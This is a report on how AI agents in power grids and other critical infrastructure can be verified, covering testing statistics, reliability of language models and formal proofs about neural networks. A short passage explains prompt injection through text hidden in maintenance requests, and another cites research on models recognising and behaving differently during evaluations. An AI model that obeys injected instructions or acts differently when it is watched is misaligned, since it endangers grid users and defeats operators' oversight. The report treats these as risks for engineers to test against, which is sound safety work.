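# Verifying the trustworthiness of AI agents that operate inside critical infrastructure

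## What AI agents do inside infrastructure, and what verifying one means

Critical infrastructure is the systems that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity grids, water supply, telecommunications, air traffic control and nuclear plants. These systems run on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves. This equipment has been automated for decades, and for most of that time the automation has followed written rules that other engineers could read. AI agents are a more recent addition. An AI agent repeatedly observes a situation, chooses actions toward a goal, and issues or recommends them.

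Verifying an AI agent inside critical infrastructure means producing evidence that it meets a stated requirement under stated conditions. The difficulty depends on where the agent operates in the control system, how it makes decisions and what it may do without approval.

### From sensor to control room

Engineers often use the Purdue model to divide operational technology into levels. From bottom to top, the levels are sensors and switches, local controllers, supervisory systems, and the business network.

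On a hot afternoon, a sensor in a substation measures the current in a high-voltage line. A local controller, a small rugged computer, collects the reading and passes it on. A protection relay beside it can open the line's breaker within a fraction of a second if the current looks like a fault. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers such readings from many substations every few seconds, and software in the control room assembles them into a picture of the whole network. An operator sees that the line is close to its limit and decides to reconnect a substation differently. The command travels back down through the same levels to a breaker, the current changes, and the sensor measures it again. This cycle of measuring, deciding and acting is called the decision loop.

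An agent can enter the loop at any level. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, have published joint guidance for infrastructure owners. They place predictive machine learning mostly in the operational levels and language models mostly in the business network, where they may work on data exported from the operational levels. The agencies also advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

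The rest of this report relies on three control-room tools, one of which is the state estimate. Meter readings are noisy, and some are missing or wrong, so software searches for the set of voltages across the network that best fits all the readings. The usual method minimises the sum of squared differences between each reading and the value that the network equations predict for it, giving more weight to more accurate meters. The result is the best available reconstruction of the network's present condition, and later calculations start from it. *Transmission Topology Optimization*, a reference page from the Idaho National Laboratory, describes switching tools that use existing state estimates and power flows to recommend switching options to the operator.

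Power flow is the calculation of how electricity divides among lines. Nobody can send power down a chosen line of a meshed network; it spreads over all available paths according to their electrical properties. In the simplest version, the DC approximation, each line obeys

flow from i to j = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / xᵢⱼ

where θ is the voltage angle at each end of the line and x is the line's reactance, roughly its resistance to alternating current. At every node the flows must also add up to what generators and customers put in and take out. Suppose three identical lines join the towns A, B and C in a triangle, and a plant at A sends 90 megawatts to customers at B. The detour through C has twice the reactance of the direct line, so 60 megawatts take the direct line and 30 take the detour. If each line can carry 70 megawatts, all is well for now. But if the direct line fails, all 90 megawatts go through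 C and both remaining lines overload. For this reason operators check a network twice, with everything in service (N-0) and after the loss of any single element (N-1). The DC approximation is fast, but it holds voltage levels constant and therefore cannot reveal a voltage problem. The full AC calculation can, and takes longer.

The last tool is the digital twin, a computer model of a particular real system that is updated with that system's data and used for prediction or testing. A published test network that researchers share is not a digital twin because it doesn't represent a particular live system. In *Digital Twin + AI*, Choi, Jain and Zhang proposed combining a digital twin of the grid with an AI model as a virtual assistant for operators.

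### Kinds of agent

Some agents follow written rules or optimise a written objective. One example is GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch transmission operator TenneT. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how it looks for ways to relieve overloaded lines by changing how lines connect inside substations, which costs almost nothing compared with paying power stations to change their output. Its first version covered nine substations. The program runs a DC power flow for every permitted arrangement at every step of the next day, under both N-0 and N-1 conditions, and keeps arrangements that stay within limits for long stretches. It then builds a graph in which each point is one arrangement at one time, and each move between points has a penalty based on line loading, the number of switching moments and the amount of switching. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the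 route through the day with the lowest total penalty. The program repeats this with different weights on the parts of the penalty, then selects 20 to 30 candidate strategies that differ from one another. TenneT's existing operational simulator recalculates these with full AC power flow, and the operator picks one or none.

In TenneT's first deployment, the tool evaluates a fixed shortlist of strategies against each day's forecast, and the team revises the list with the operators at longer intervals, for example monthly. Computing new strategies each evening took too long, and operators needed time to understand an unfamiliar strategy before they could responsibly use it. Viebahn and colleagues report that simple strategies often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent, but they left a systematic comparison over many days to a later article.

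Other agents learn their behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for good outcomes and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that maps what it observes to an action. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presented such an agent on a simulated network of 14 nodes, 5 generators and 17 lines. The agent, called GridMind (a later language-model agent has the same name), observed the voltage at each node and chose one of five voltage settings for each generator, giving 3,125 possible combinations. Early in training, it needed more than one attempt to correct a bad starting condition. By episode 5,000, it corrected a case with six voltage violations in a single action. The policy it followed was stored in the numerical weights of a neural network rather than written by an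 engineer.

In a language-model agent, the model reads a request and writes a structured call to an engineering program, such as an instruction to run a power flow with a certain line out of service. Ordinary software executes the call and returns the result as text, and the model then makes another call or writes its answer. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, argue for a strict division of labour: the model plans and explains, a trusted solver computes, and a separate check controls which numbers reach the operator. This division matters because a language model is trained to predict text, and nothing in that training enforces the laws of electrical circuits, so it can write an impossible dispatch schedule as fluently as a feasible one. In their tests, a model that wrote electric-car charging schedules on its own left 7.5 to 9.5 times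 as much demand unserved as the same kind of model calling an optimiser. Even with the division of labour, their agent for diagnosing network failures repaired only 17 of 39 cases in simulation, though it cut the total number of limit violations by about half.

### How much an agent may do alone

Agents that work the same way can be given different levels of authority. An agent that advises recommends an action, and the operator decides whether to enter the command. An agent that acts after approval prepares the full command, which takes effect once a person consents. An agent that acts alone sends commands without waiting for approval, and people learn of them afterwards. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, a survey of agents in power systems, robotics, high-performance computing and communication networks, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) call for a similar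 separation of privileges. They also warn against treating advice as harmless, since a recommendation can influence what an operator does under time pressure. Advice may also narrow the operator's choices, because an operator who compares 25 strategies never sees the ones the program discarded.

Simple automation, such as the protection relay in a substation, has always acted on its own, and grid operators already use schemes that switch equipment automatically when a predefined event occurs. Software with less transparent rules has now begun to receive the same authority.

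The clearest case is Optimizer Autopilot, a tool that the Swiss national transmission operator uses to keep generation and consumption in balance (Swissgrid, 2026). Whenever the two differ, the operator must activate control energy, which is reserve power that suppliers offer on a market. The tool forecasts how much the grid will soon need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them automatically. It began as decision support, which busy staff hardly used, and went into live operation as an autopilot between January and May 2025. Operators now regularly review its results after it has acted. Swissgrid does not name the technique behind the tool or publish an error rate. The autopilot's range of actions is narrow, since it chooses among offers of reserve power and Swissgrid does not describe it opening breakers or reconfiguring substations.

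Elsewhere, the documented agents give advice. TenneT uses *GridOptions* this way, and *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis written with the company in 2025, confirms that such control-room tools still only provide context and recommendations.

The best-documented language-model case is in California, though accounts differ on how far along it is. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* announced a pilot at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid. The tool, Genie, would check requests to take lines and power stations out of service for maintenance, and operators would keep the final decision. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that in July 2025 staff were testing Genie's four agents one at a time and planned to integrate them in December. The claim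 that Genie is now in production comes from Khuhro, an executive of the company that built it, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a 2026 industry panel. Khuhro reports that Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, before human reviewers start work, but doesn't say how often it overlooks a problem, which a sceptical operator would want to know.

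Other operators are earlier in the process. In Texas, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes how machine learning can give operators real-time recommendations. A review by NESO, Britain's system operator, found a handful of transmission operators in the early stages of applying machine learning to network switching. NESO's own *Network Topology Optimisation* project ended with an implementation plan.

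Learned switching and voltage control are still mainly research topics. *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control*, for instance, aims to train agents that choose network configurations and to test them on models of real grids, with a control-room recommender as a future goal. It is unclear whether any operator runs a policy like GridMind's on a live grid. Most of the language-model agents in the survey by Al-Refai and colleagues have also been demonstrated on test networks and curated tasks. None of the operators above describes a language model that sends commands to physical equipment by itself.

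All these cases come from the electricity sector. Water utilities, telecom networks and air navigation providers run loops with the same structure, and the lack of cases from them here is not evidence that they don't use agents.

### Verification, validation and trust

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification asks whether a system meets its requirement, and validation asks whether the requirement was the right one. Suppose that an agent must keep every voltage within 5 percent of its nominal value, and that it does so in every condition it will face. Verification has succeeded. If the agent achieves this by pushing so much current through one line that the line overheats, the requirement was incomplete, and no amount of further testing against it would have brought that to light. (Writers on language-model agents also use "validation" for the step in which software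 checks a proposed action. That is a different thing.)

Both differ from the trust that people feel. Swissgrid reports that control-room staff met its first prototype with scepticism and asked why a machine should do better at a task they had performed for decades. After open discussions, the company brought in interns to help in the control centre, which raised the tool's usage rate until the automated version arrived. This may have been sensible management, since an unused tool brings no benefit, but a usage rate measures only reliance. It does not show whether the tool meets a requirement, because staff can rely on a tool that is wrong or ignore one that is right.

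Test results are better evidence, provided one checks which claim they support. The 2019 GridMind paper suggested that a trained model can be trusted more if it performs well on many unseen episodes. A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) re-examined the experiment. Even with every load at 120 percent of normal, no voltage in the test network fell below about 1.01 times its nominal value, far above the lower limit of 0.95. However, three generators in the standard version of the network start out above the upper limit. The agent had learned only two sets of generator settings, which between them worked in every scenario. This result supported the claim that those two sets suffice for the scenarios tested, but gave very little support to the claim that the agent can regulate voltage, which is how a reader would naturally have interpreted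 it.

Verifying that an agent is trustworthy requires breaking that word into claims someone could check. Al-Refai and colleagues offer a useful starting point with five dimensions. An agent should stay within its limits (safety and constraint satisfaction), behave acceptably when conditions are bad or unfamiliar (robustness and reliability), let people inspect why it acted (transparency and interpretability), leave a record that lets them assign responsibility (accountability and auditability), and resist leaks and manipulation (privacy and security). They treat trustworthiness as a property of the whole workflow, which they divide into ten stages: perception, reasoning, planning, tool use, communication, memory update, validation, action, monitoring and audit. For each dimension, they ask what could go wrong, which mechanism prevents or detects it, and what evidence exists that the mechanism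 works.

A single agent can rate high on one dimension and low on another. The survey rates simple agents that alternate reasoning with tool calls high on transparency, because they leave a readable trace, and low on safety, because any limits on them usually come from the tools around them. The table below gives an example claim for each dimension about an agent that switches lines. The fallback controller in the second row is a simpler, already trusted controller that takes over when the agent fails.

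| Dimension | A claim someone could check | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and constraint satisfaction | No approved action overloads a line | Power-flow results for every approved action |
| Robustness and reliability | If any one meter fails, the agent stays within limits or the fallback controller takes over | Stress tests with missing and delayed data |
| Transparency and interpretability | If the agent names a line limit as its reason, relaxing that limit changes its choice | Repeated runs with the limit altered |
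| Accountability and auditability | An investigator can trace any command to its inputs, software version and approver | Tamper-evident logs |
| Privacy and security | Text hidden in a maintenance request cannot make the agent use a forbidden tool | Simulated attacks; restricted permissions |

A task success rate is not enough to answer any of these questions. In one evaluation of general software agents that the survey cites, the agents completed 24.3 percent of their tasks but only 15.0 percent without breaking a safety policy, so they broke at least one policy in more than a third of the tasks they completed.

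Even "no approved action overloads a line" is too vague to verify. It doesn't specify which limit applies, whether the limit must also hold after a failure, or what conditions the requirement covers. A more precise version might be: "For every action the gate approves, an AC power flow calculated from the current state estimate shows every line below its continuous rating, both with all equipment in service (N-0) and after the loss of any single component (N-1), as long as demand stays within the agent's operating domain." The gate is a component outside the agent that approves or rejects each proposed action before it takes effect. The operating domain is the range of conditions for which engineers have designed and assessed the agent. Engineers call the states in which every stated limit holds the "safe set", and much of verification means showing that an agent's actions keep the system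 inside it.

In the triangle of towns, an agent might propose raising the output at A to 60 megawatts. The gate calculates that the direct line would carry 40 megawatts and the detour 20, and that each remaining line would carry 60 if the direct one failed. These are all below the limit of 70, so the gate approves the proposal. But if faulty readings left out another 30 megawatts flowing from A to B, losing the direct line would put 90 megawatts on the detour and overload its lines, even though the claim about the calculation would still be true.

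## Why these agents are hard to verify

The triangle of towns was easy to check because its requirement fitted into one sentence and the gate could calculate every consequence of an action. Both conditions rarely hold in control rooms. Some of the difficulties affect any software that controls physical equipment, even when an engineer can read its rules line by line. Learned policies and language models make several of these difficulties worse and add new ones.

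### Requirements and consequences

Nobody has written down everything that a good air traffic controller does. Software can check that aircraft stay the required distance apart, but controllers also balance efficiency, orderliness and other aims in ways that depend on the situation. An agent could keep every pair of aircraft far enough apart and still leave the next controller with many crossing routes to sort out. In *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) describe a simulator they built with the British air navigation provider NATS to train and assess AI agents on traffic over England. They argue that automated methods alone, including formal proof, cannot validate such agents because these methods do not capture the judgements of trained controllers.

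Requirements about risk can be just as incomplete. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of a new alarm system that must not make a plant more dangerous. Whether it succeeds depends on how many false alarms it raises, how many dangers it misses, how it presents alarms and how much training the operators have had. Unless someone decides how to weigh these factors against one another, there is no definite claim to verify. A proof doesn't fill this gap, because it applies to a written description of the system and its surroundings, and that description leaves out the weighting.

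A second difficulty is that an agent's actions change the conditions for its later decisions. If an agent reconnects a substation at two o'clock, every later reading comes from a network it has altered, and a poor choice at two may leave fewer good choices at three. Al-Refai and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate over repeated cycles and that some actions are irreversible. Even without this feedback, small error rates add up. If an agent has a 99 percent chance of getting each step right and its mistakes are independent, it completes 50 steps without a mistake only about 61 percent of the time. In practice, the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because an early one can push the network into conditions that the agent handles badly.

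The loop also makes it hard to judge an action afterwards. If a line stays within its limit after the agent switches a substation, the switching may have prevented an overload, or there may have been no overload to prevent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses the same problem in self-driving cars, where a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. The assessor has to use data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on the model used for the reconstruction. Conventional automatic switching schemes raise the same question, but an engineer can at least read the rule that triggered the switching.

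### The arithmetic of rare failures

An operator might treat the agent as a black box and test it until its record is good enough. The rarer failures have to be, the longer this takes.

Suppose the agent fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

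(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. To show that an agent fails in no more than 1 of 10,000 decisions, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take almost three and a half years if the agent makes one decision an hour. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the tester then needs about 47,000 trials in total.

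The same rule requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 342,000 years, to support a target of one failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite such a target for civil aircraft, in which catastrophic failure conditions must occur less than once per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one over 30 years. They also cite an American air traffic control computer that was allowed to be unavailable for no more than about three seconds a year. Many agents do not need such strict targets. A tool that suggests maintenance dates can be wrong fairly often without endangering anyone, provided somebody checks its suggestions.

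This calculation assumes that the tests are independent. An agent that decides every five minutes reaches 30,000 decisions in 104 days, but consecutive decisions concern almost the same network, and a test that begins in May will not include a single winter evening. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) addresses part of this problem with a model in which one failure can change the probability that the next execution fails. No such model can show how the agent would perform in winter if the test did not include it.

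In 1993 two papers argued that testing could not show that software meets the most demanding reliability targets. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. If 10,000 copies ran in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

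They then examined ways to shorten the wait, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In an experimental program they re-analysed, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

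Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing a particular system for longer may not show how often its versions fail together, because versions that do so once in 10 million hours would probably get through a century of testing without a joint failure. The same problems presumably apply to polling several language models, especially if they were trained on much the same text.

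Butler and Finelli found one exception, which matters for infrastructure because many infrastructure decisions are slow. If each test lasts a tenth of a second, the same target that takes 1.14 million years to test in a system with ten inputs per second takes only 31.7 years in a system with one input per hour. However, a language-model agent may need a minute per test, which raises the figure to 19,000 years on one machine. Thousands of machines could divide the work, but something must also check whether each answer was correct.

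Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. If the assessor starts out knowing nothing, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. An assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours, and wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, must essentially have believed that before testing began.

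A good development process does not easily justify the belief that a system will fail only once in a billion hours. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in each of ten earlier projects, and the assessor had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds in the eleventh is 11/12. That is encouraging, but it leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the new system is not reliable enough.

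### Replies to the argument

Assessors usually accept this arithmetic and try to reduce what testing has to prove, for example by making better use of prior knowledge. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a method for this called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors can seldom justify a complete set of prior beliefs, but they may be able to defend a single statement about the failure rate. The method uses whichever set of beliefs consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic answer.

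Suppose engineers want to show that an agent fails at most once in 10,000 decisions, and before any testing they are 90 percent sure that it fails at most once in 100,000. In the most pessimistic case, it fails exactly once in 100,000 decisions if they are right and just over once in 10,000 if they are wrong. They then need about 8,300 failure-free trials for 95 percent confidence, instead of the 30,000 they would need without prior knowledge. If they are only 50 percent sure at the start, they need about 32,700, so the prior knowledge doesn't reduce the number of trials.

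*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the testing of autonomous vehicles to a feasible amount. For a new model of protection relay, engineers can base that confidence on decades of experience with similar devices, but it is hard to see what would justify 90 percent confidence in an agent built on a language model released a few months ago. The service records may also be too coarse. Salako and Muhammad show that if a log records a safety monitor's failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, claims based on it can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

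Simulation can concentrate testing on rare events. Suppose a grid has the same two lines out at once in 1 hour of every 10,000. Collecting 3,000 such hours in service would take more than 3,000 years, but a simulator can start every run with both lines out. If the agent completes 3,000 independent one-hour runs without failing, its failure rate in that condition is at most about 1 in 1,000 per hour. The condition then adds no more than about one failure per 10 million hours to the agent's overall failure rate. Importance sampling extends this idea by simulating rare conditions more often than they really occur and giving their results correspondingly less weight.

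The saving depends on knowing how often the two lines fail together and on a simulator that behaves like the grid when they do. It also doesn't cover conditions that nobody thought to simulate. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They argued that the doubt was now whether the test equipment was trustworthy and could tell a right answer from a wrong one. They also denied ever having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though other writers often credited them with one. In their view, the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for.

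For infrastructure, the most useful response seems to be to claim less about the complicated part of a system and more about a simple part. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argued that designers should keep systems manageable for formal and statistical analysis, for instance by limiting the number of interacting components. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini similarly advised putting safety functions in separate, simple subsystems. They cited British nuclear guidance that did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant with a stricter target also needed separate safeguards. For an AI agent, this means moving the safety claim from the agent to the gate and the fallback controller.

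Simple software can also be assessed for the chance that it has no faults at all. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini suggested that good design practice and proof are better evidence that a program is free of faults than that it fails at some particular low rate. An assessor might reasonably give a few hundred lines of checking code a substantial probability of being perfect, which would be hard to defend for a neural network. However, a simple component can protect only requirements it can calculate. A gate can compare the current in a line with its rating, but it has no formula for how orderly the air traffic over London is.

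### What learning adds

An engineer can read the rule in a protection relay and work out what it will do at a current that nobody has tested. This is harder with larger conventional programs because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a tiny change in input can produce a completely different output. A reviewer can still examine the branches in those programs' code. A learned policy has only the weights of its neural network, and proofs about such networks cover only limited properties and conditions.

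This matters most outside the operating domain. Suppose a voltage-control agent has learned from ten years of demand data, and then a cluster of data centres opens nearby and sheds its whole load within a second whenever the voltage dips. The agent will still produce an action, and unless its designers have added a separate check, operators won't be able to tell from the action that the conditions were unfamiliar. Al-Refai and colleagues cite safety guidance that designers should define the operating domain, detect when the system leaves it and switch to a safe fallback. Detection can be difficult because every reading may be in its usual range while the combination is new.

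Training can leave an agent able to handle a narrower range of situations than its designers intended. Pepper and colleagues explain that when a simulator has no random variation, many learning methods fit the exact flight paths it produces and then do poorly on real traffic. Their own simulator therefore varies climb rates, speeds and other aspects of aircraft performance, using a model fitted to historical flights. They say a full safety assessment would also cover rare events such as radio failures and aircraft entering airspace without permission, which they discuss as future work.

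Updates undermine evidence that engineers have already collected, a problem that is also older than AI. Littlewood and Strigini noted that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that the only apparent way to regain confidence is to run the changed program for a long time without trouble. In some large systems that had been fixed many times, another fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Engineers who change one module of a conventional program can sometimes show that the rest is untouched, but retraining a neural network may alter every weight. The retrained network may perform better on summer evenings but worse after a storm, and the 30,000 clean trials are evidence only about the policy it replaced.

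Discarding the old record entirely would be wasteful. Salako and Muhammad review statistical methods that carry over some of the evidence from before a change, for example by assuming that the new version is an improvement. But that assumption is what the operator of a retrained agent needs to check. Keeping the model fixed avoids the problem only for a while, because the grid around it keeps changing.

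### What language models add

Given the same inputs and internal state, a conventional controller normally produces the same output, but a language model often doesn't. Language models generate text by choosing among likely next words, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at a temperature of zero, where the model should always choose the most likely word, results can differ. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change one word, which may change all the text that follows.

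*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research tasks and simulated customer service. To measure consistency, it ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero for models that had that setting. If an agent succeeds on a task in a fraction p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and only 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five.

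Rabanser and colleagues found that all the models they tested, including the newest, were only modestly consistent. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. In a substation this could be serious, because opening a breaker before closing the alternative path cuts off customers, while the reverse order keeps them supplied. Many models were also sensitive to how an instruction was worded, although most coped well with simulated tool failures. Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose substantially. The tasks did not include infrastructure, so it is uncertain how far the figures carry over.

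Because of this variation, passing a scenario once shows little about whether an agent will pass it again. Repeated runs can measure the variation, but they multiply the cost. *RestoreBench* (2026), which tests language-model agents on power-flow calculations that fail to reach a solution, ran each combination of model, design and scenario only once, at a total cost of about $978. Each result is therefore a single sample from a random process. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026), a benchmark for studies of how power systems respond to disturbances, calls an agent's result reproducible when its statistics are stable over repeated runs, even if the transcripts differ. It also lists updates to hosted models as one cause of changed behaviour, so an operator using a supplier's hosted model may no longer be running the version it tested.

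Language models can also mistake text in their data for instructions. An ordinary program for processing maintenance requests stores a contractor's comment as data and never executes it. A language model reads the comment and its operator's instructions as one stream of text. If the comment says to mark the outage as approved, the model may do so. A low average failure rate offers little reassurance, because an attacker doesn't pick requests at random. Even if 30,000 ordinary requests pass without an error, an attacker can keep trying different wordings until one works.

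Finally, a model may behave differently in a test because it recognises the test. A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, summarised in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), found that leading models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use better than chance, though less well than a simple human baseline. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in service. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that it might also behave worse, because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences. The evidence on how much this changes behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same after saying that they are being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise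 the evaluation. This research concerns general-purpose models, and it is unclear how often an agent would notice that it was in a control-room simulator or act differently as a result.

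## Proving properties of a learned controller

Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A neural network is a fixed formula once its training ends, so for some networks, engineers can prove that a claim holds for every input in a region.

### What a proof has to show

Such a claim names a network f, a region X of inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs. The proof has to establish that

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

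For a network that sets the output of power stations, X might contain every combination of loads between 60 and 100 percent of their maximum, and Y every setting within the stations' ratings. X serves as the operating domain, and the proof does not apply outside it. A single counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y, refutes the claim.

Most of the networks in this section consist largely of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result by zero, so it is either off (its output is zero) or on (it passes the sum along unchanged). A network with two such neurons is enough to show how a proof works:

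f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2

The quickest method tracks only the smallest and largest value that each neuron can produce. Here the first neuron ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so their difference must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but loose, because an output of −1 would need the first neuron to be 0, which happens only at x = 0, and the second to be 1, which happens only at x = 2.

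Splitting the input range at x = 1, where the second neuron switches on, makes the bounds exact. From 0 to 1 the second neuron is off, so f(x) = x. From 1 to 2 both neurons are on, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true output range is therefore 0 to 1.

| Claim about the output | With interval bounds (−1 to 2) | After splitting at x = 1 (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 2.5 | Proved | Proved |
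| Never above 1.5 | Undecided | Proved |
| Never negative | Undecided | Proved |
| Never above 0.8 | Undecided | Refuted, for example by x = 1 |

Loose bounds can leave a claim undecided, but they cannot make a false claim look true. When a claim is undecided, the engineer doesn't know whether the controller or the method is at fault.

### Exact methods and bounding methods

One exact method, mixed-integer programming, gives each neuron a variable b that equals 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose the neuron's weighted sum z is known to lie between l, which is negative, and u, which is positive. Four inequalities then tie the neuron's output y to z:

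y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·b,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − b)

They force y to be 0 if b is 0 and to equal z if b is 1. Everything else in a ReLU network is linear, so a standard solver can search for the input in X whose output exceeds a limit by the most. If the solver finishes, it returns the exact worst case and the input that causes it. Satisfiability solvers instead determine whether any input in X produces an output outside Y. They treat each neuron as an either-or statement in a long logical formula.

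Exact methods slow down because every neuron that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases. Twenty such neurons allow about a million combinations, and 150 allow about 10⁴⁵. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main limit on satisfiability solvers. Good solvers rule out most combinations without examining them, but nobody knows a method that does so for every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the annual competition's test sets, which turns random logic puzzles into networks that can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

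Bounding methods trade some precision for speed. The better ones enclose each undecided neuron between two straight lines and carry these lines through the network. In the example, the second neuron never rises above the line x/2, so f(x) is at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative. The lower line passes through zero at x = 1 and may have any slope from 0 to 1. A slope of 0 gives only f(x) ≤ x, which allows values up to 2, but a slope of 1 gives f(x) ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1, so the method finds the true range without splitting. The best tools in the 2026 competition combine such lines with splitting and run the calculation on graphics processors.

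### Collision avoidance

The field's standard test comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 neural networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five measurements and scores five turn advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A property to prove might be that "no turn needed" never has the lowest score when another aircraft is close and straight ahead.

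*Reluplex* (2017) checked claims about these networks with a satisfiability solver designed for ReLU neurons. The solver handles the linear parts of the problem immediately and postpones the either-or choices. *DeepSafe* (2017), which used the solver, notes that many of those choices then never need to be made. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, but the original checks took between seconds and days, and some did not finish.

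Researchers have since settled on 186 combinations of network and claim as a benchmark. In 2026, three tools decided all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved the claim in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. Each counterexample is a specific situation that engineers can replay in a simulator.

### Limits in a power network

Grid operators repeatedly solve a problem called optimal power flow, which means finding the output from each power station that meets demand at the lowest cost while keeping every line and generator within its limits. A neural network trained on solved examples can produce an answer much faster than a conventional solver, but nothing guarantees that its answers will stay within those limits.

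In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) were the first to compute how badly a neural network trained to solve optimal power flow could violate the grid's constraints. They used the DC approximation on test grids of 9 to 300 nodes and let each load vary independently between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum. For every grid, they solved 100,000 random cases, trained networks with three layers of 50 neurons, and used mixed-integer programming to find the worst violation anywhere in this load range.

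On average the networks looked harmless, with violations below 0.5 percent of the grid's maximum load. The worst cases looked very different:

| Grid | Worst generator violation in the data | Proven worst case | Worst line violation in the data | Proven worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 nodes | 2.5 MW | 2.8 MW | 1.8 MW | 1.9 MW |
| 57 nodes | 4.2 MW | 23.7 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| 118 nodes | 149.4 MW | 997.8 MW | 15.6 MW | 510.8 MW |
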